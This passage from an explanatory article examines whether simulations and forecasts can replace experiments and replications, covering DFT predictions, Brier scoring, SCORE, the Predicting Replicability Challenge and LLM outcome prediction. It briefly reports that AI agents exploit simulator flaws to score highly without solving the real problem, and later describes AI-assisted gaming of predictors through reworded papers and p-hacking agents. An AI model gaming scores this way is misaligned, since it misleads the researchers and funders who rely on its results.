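Researchers can simulate disorder too, but Cheetham and Seshadri say that existing methods need too much computing to apply at GNoME's scale. Faster computers and neural networks may change that, but researchers would still have to find out which effects matter, often through a failed experiment. Three of A-Lab's failures came from errors in the calculations. In one case, DFT calculations had wrongly shown LaMnO<sub>3</sub>, a well-known compound, to be highly unstable, which made the target look more stable than it was.

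AI agents add another risk. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents are good at finding flaws in a simulator that let them score highly without solving the real problem. The more thoroughly an agent searches, the more likely it is to find such a flaw. They recommend using simulations to filter ideas, but not to replace experiments.

The better earlier experiments have checked a simulation on similar cases, the more testing it can save. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) describes a team that tried to make 16 compounds predicted to be stable and obtained 15, all with the predicted order and at previously unreported compositions. Another team looked for predicted compounds in six combinations of three elements. It found new compounds in only one, and they weren't the predicted ones. The first team had worked in a family of compounds whose stability chemists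 already understood well. In such a family, a laboratory could reasonably make a few of the predicted compounds and trust the calculation for most of the others. In an unfamiliar family, it would need to make many more before it knew how far to trust the calculation.

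## Forecasting which findings will replicate

A materials laboratory can use calculated energies to choose which crystals to make. Social scientists have no such calculation for their claims, but they can use forecasts from people or computer models of which claims will replicate. Because a forecast takes minutes and a replication can take years, accurate enough forecasts would let funders skip many replications.

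### Scoring a forecast

Forecasters usually state a probability that each claim will replicate. The Brier score is the average squared gap between those probabilities and what happened:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the claim replicates and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5², or 0.25, whether or not the claims replicate. Someone who picks probabilities at random scores about 0.33.

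The score has three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty is the replication rate times the failure rate, so it peaks at 0.25 when half the claims replicate. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate claims that replicate from claims that don't. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual replication rates.

Suppose half of 100 claims replicate. One forecaster gives 50 claims a 70% chance and the other 50 a 30% chance, and 35 of the first group and 15 of the second replicate. Her probabilities match the observed rates, so she has no calibration error. Each group's rate differs from the overall rate by 0.2, so her resolution is 0.2², or 0.04. This improves her Brier score, where lower is better, from 0.25 to 0.21. A second forecaster sorts the claims in the same way but gives them chances of 90% and 10%.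 His probabilities are each off by 0.2, so his calibration error is 0.04, which cancels his resolution. He scores 0.25, the same as someone who gives every claim a 50% chance.

No forecaster can expect a Brier score of zero, because chance affects every replication. If replications each have a 65% chance of detecting a real effect, even a forecaster who knows this and forecasts 65% each time will average 0.65 × 0.35, or about 0.23.

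### People and machines in SCORE

SCORE, the project that replicated claims from 164 social science papers, paid two teams to collect human forecasts. In the repliCATS project, small groups judged each claim, discussed it and judged it again, and the organisers combined the answers mathematically. *repliCATS-SCORE* describes the data on 4,000 claims. The other team, Replication Markets, ran surveys and prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if a claim replicates. If a contract that pays $1 sells for 60 cents, the price implies a 60% chance that the claim will replicate.

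*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* checked both sets of forecasts against 37 replications. Both had a median AUC of 0.76. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. As yes-or-no predictions, the markets were right 73% of the time and the groups 68%, with a margin of error of about 15 points. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives success rates of 78% and 76%, but it uses the best-performing metric for each method, which makes both look more accurate. The New York Times reports that experts were right about three-quarters of the time on 132 replications.

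Experts also tend to be too optimistic. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, studied forecasts for well-known psychology experiments. The prediction markets forecast that 70% would replicate, and 57% did. Market prices correlated with outcomes at 0.43, though the confidence interval was wide (0.07 to 0.69). The researchers concluded that forecasts should complement replications more than replace them.

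The p-value may already contain much of what experts know about whether a finding will replicate. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) presents a model that uses only the original studies' test statistics and the rules that replicators followed to set their sample sizes. On 70 earlier replications, its Brier score was 0.216, compared with 0.220 for prediction markets. The difference is negligible, but the model costs almost nothing to run. It implies that a finding in experimental economics with a p-value of 0.05 has only a 25% chance of being significant again in a repeat of the same size. The chance is 40% at a p-value of 0.01 and reaches 80% only at about 0.00006.

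SCORE's three machine systems did worse than its experts at predicting replication. One ran prediction markets populated by bots, and the others used methods such as modelling each paper's features and the structure of its arguments. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, explain that the teams had few replication outcomes to work with and designed the systems to predict expert judgements. The systems' scores had roughly the same distribution as the experts' scores but didn't separate replicable claims from the rest. Since the experts' forecasts did, the systems probably didn't capture whatever made those forecasts informative.

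Earlier results had looked better. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, reported a statistical model with 70% accuracy and an AUC of 0.77. But they had used cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out studies from the same collection as its training data, so a model can score well by learning quirks of that collection that don't apply elsewhere.

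### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

In 2025, the Center for Open Science launched the Predicting Replicability Challenge, a public contest to see whether newer methods could do better. Each team received hundreds of past replication outcomes for training and a set of new claims to forecast, each with the text of the result, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. Teams could use any automated method, including language models. The predictions were blind because the replication results weren't yet public.

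| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of claims | SCORE | SCORE | Health behaviour |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate, top-rated fifth | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate, bottom-rated fifth | – | 33% | 29% |

In the first round, every team beat random guessing, but none beat a constant answer of 50%. The organisers then released the outcomes for training. In the second round, every team's best set of forecasts beat the constant answer's score of 0.25, and the median AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.66, according to the Center for Open Science preprint on the first two rounds. That was still below the 0.76 of SCORE's human forecasters. These counts also slightly overstate the teams' performance because they use each team's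 best set of forecasts. In the first round, for example, each team could enter three.

The third round was a harder test because its claims came from a different project, on health behaviour. The forecasts still distinguished fairly well between claims that replicated and claims that didn't, but the probabilities were less accurate, especially the highest ones. The Center for Open Science suggests that the teams had become used to the higher replication rates of the first two rounds. If all of a team's forecasts are 10 percentage points too high, that adds 0.1², or 0.01, to its Brier score. This could push a team from 0.245 to above 0.25, the score for forecasting 50% on every claim, but it can't explain the several scores that were much worse. Those models were probably also overconfident about particular claims, perhaps because they relied on patterns that held in SCORE but not in health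 research. With only 41 claims, luck could also explain part of the decline.

Before the third round, the Center for Open Science said automated forecasts would need to score consistently below 0.20 to be a workable way of evaluating research. It promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026 but had apparently not published one by early December. Andrew Tyner, a scientist at the centre, told the *Times* in April that AI's predictions were "still not that impressive", though he thought they might have some merit.

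### Markets that mix people and AI agents

Combining human and machine forecasts might help if people and machines make different mistakes. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes markets in which 97 researchers and a set of software agents traded on 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields. The team ran the markets in April 2023, so the agents are older than the publication date suggests. The agents had been trained on 402 replications, using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics, authors, journal and funding. The researchers could read the papers.

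Chakravorti and colleagues have very thin evidence for their conclusion that the mixed markets generally matched or beat the agents alone. The published prices give Brier scores of 0.246 for the mixed markets and 0.249 for the agents, both barely better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. A review on PREreview, written with help from AI models, points out that the agents predicted success for all 30 claims. Since 17 of the claims replicated, the agents were right 17 times, compared with 16 for the mixed markets.

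In economics, sociology and psychology, people also traded without agents. They scored 0.244 on those 15 claims, compared with 0.258 for the mixed markets. Fifteen claims are too few to show which method is best, but the scores give no reason to think that adding these agents improved on people trading alone.

### Predicting experiments that nobody has run

Researchers would save even more if they could predict an experiment's result before running it. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, a *Nature* study led by the Harvard psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar, covers 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The team asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond under each experimental condition. The simulated effects correlated strongly with the 469 measured effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation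 held for studies that weren't public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorized results don't explain it.

But GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects. If every predicted effect were twice the real one, the two would still correlate perfectly. A charity could use such predictions to decide which of ten messages to test first, but not to calculate whether the best one was worth its cost. On 15 very large studies that each tested many treatments, the correlations were lower, though still similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

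Models do much worse in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (2026) reports that they predicted experimental outcomes correctly 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. But the experts were better at judging which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without the experiment to about 80% on those they considered predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% regardless of their confidence. A laboratory could therefore skip some experiments on an expert's advice, but it could not use a model's confidence to decide which of its predictions to rely on.

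Specialised training can improve a language model's forecasts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) used 11,488 pairs of competing ideas from AI research, with the winner of each pair determined by public benchmark scores. After training on such pairs, small models predicted the winner better than much larger general-purpose ones. AI research suits this approach because benchmarks supply thousands of outcomes quickly and cheaply, and few other fields have anything similar.

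Where no such outcomes exist, researchers have to compare models' judgements with expert opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether models can choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November. Two scored near chance, and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. Luck can shift a score on 92 pairs by about 10 points either way, so even 60% barely differs from guessing. The newer models' results suggest that general progress in AI hasn't improved this kind of judgement.

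The Agency Fund's *Prediction Tournament*, a larger contest, will test forecasts of the results of unfinished randomised trials. The Fund plans to release the trials' analysis plans in December 2026 and collect forecasts by March 2027. It will score the forecasts as the trial results come in, and expects to name the winners in January 2028.

### What the forecasts are good for

Current forecasts are good enough to help decide what to test. Being in the top-rated fifth multiplied a claim's odds of replicating by about 2.9 in the challenge's second round and about 1.8 in the third. Even a modest improvement in ranking helps when few claims can be tested. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues used a market to select studies for replication. Of the 12 studies with the highest prices, 83% replicated, compared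 with 33% of the 12 with the lowest.

The forecasts are not accurate enough to replace replication. A successful replication with 80% power multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 16, far more than a high forecast can. Around three in ten of the bottom-rated claims in the last two rounds replicated, so a funder who rejected them all would discard many sound findings. Forecasts also add no new data. They apply the results of earlier replications to similar papers, and if researchers stopped running replications, nobody would notice when those results no longer applied.

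Which claims are best to test depends on how the results will be used. Someone looking for a finding to build on should start with the claims forecast as most likely to replicate. A health ministry about to spend millions on a programme should test the claim behind it even if the forecast is 80%, because a one-in-five chance of failure is expensive at that scale.

### AI-written papers and authors who write for the score

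A predictor trained on past papers learns which features went with replication when people did the research. A clear methods section may have predicted replication because careful researchers tended to write one, but a language model can write an equally clear section for a careless study. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared AI research proposals with papers that human researchers later published, without knowing which was which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A predictor that relies on good presentation would therefore overrate the AI proposals.

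The p-value can also become a misleading predictor of replication. Vu and Faridani argue that nudging a p-value from 0.06 to 0.049 hardly matters, since findings with either value replicate about equally often. But an agent that tries hundreds of analyses may get a p-value of 0.001 from an unremarkable result, and a model fitted to human research would greatly overestimate that result's chance of replicating.

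Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, found a similar weakness in models that use text descriptions of experiments to predict human behaviour. The models learned accidental patterns and could make wildly wrong predictions under new conditions, sometimes reversing the true relationship. Standard validation didn't reveal the problem. The challenge's third round suggests that a predictor can become less well calibrated even when it is moved from one set of human-written papers to another. Nobody has yet run a comparable contest on AI-written papers, so the claims in those papers could be more or less replicable than predicted.

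If journals or funders start to use a predictor, authors will write to score well on it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. Some changes, such as larger samples, would be welcome, but rewording a paper takes less work. Suppose that wording alone shifts a paper's score randomly, with a standard deviation of 5 points. An author who has an AI system write 100 versions and submits the highest-scoring one will gain about 12 points on average without changing the finding.

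Keeping the predictor secret would make it harder for authors to raise their scores without improving their research, but they could still learn from which papers scored well. Basing the score on things that are hard to fake, such as raw data and a plan filed before the study began, would be safer. Funders should also replicate a random sample of papers, including low-rated ones, and publish the results. If authors have learned to inflate their scores, high-rated papers in the sample will start to fail more often than their scores predict.
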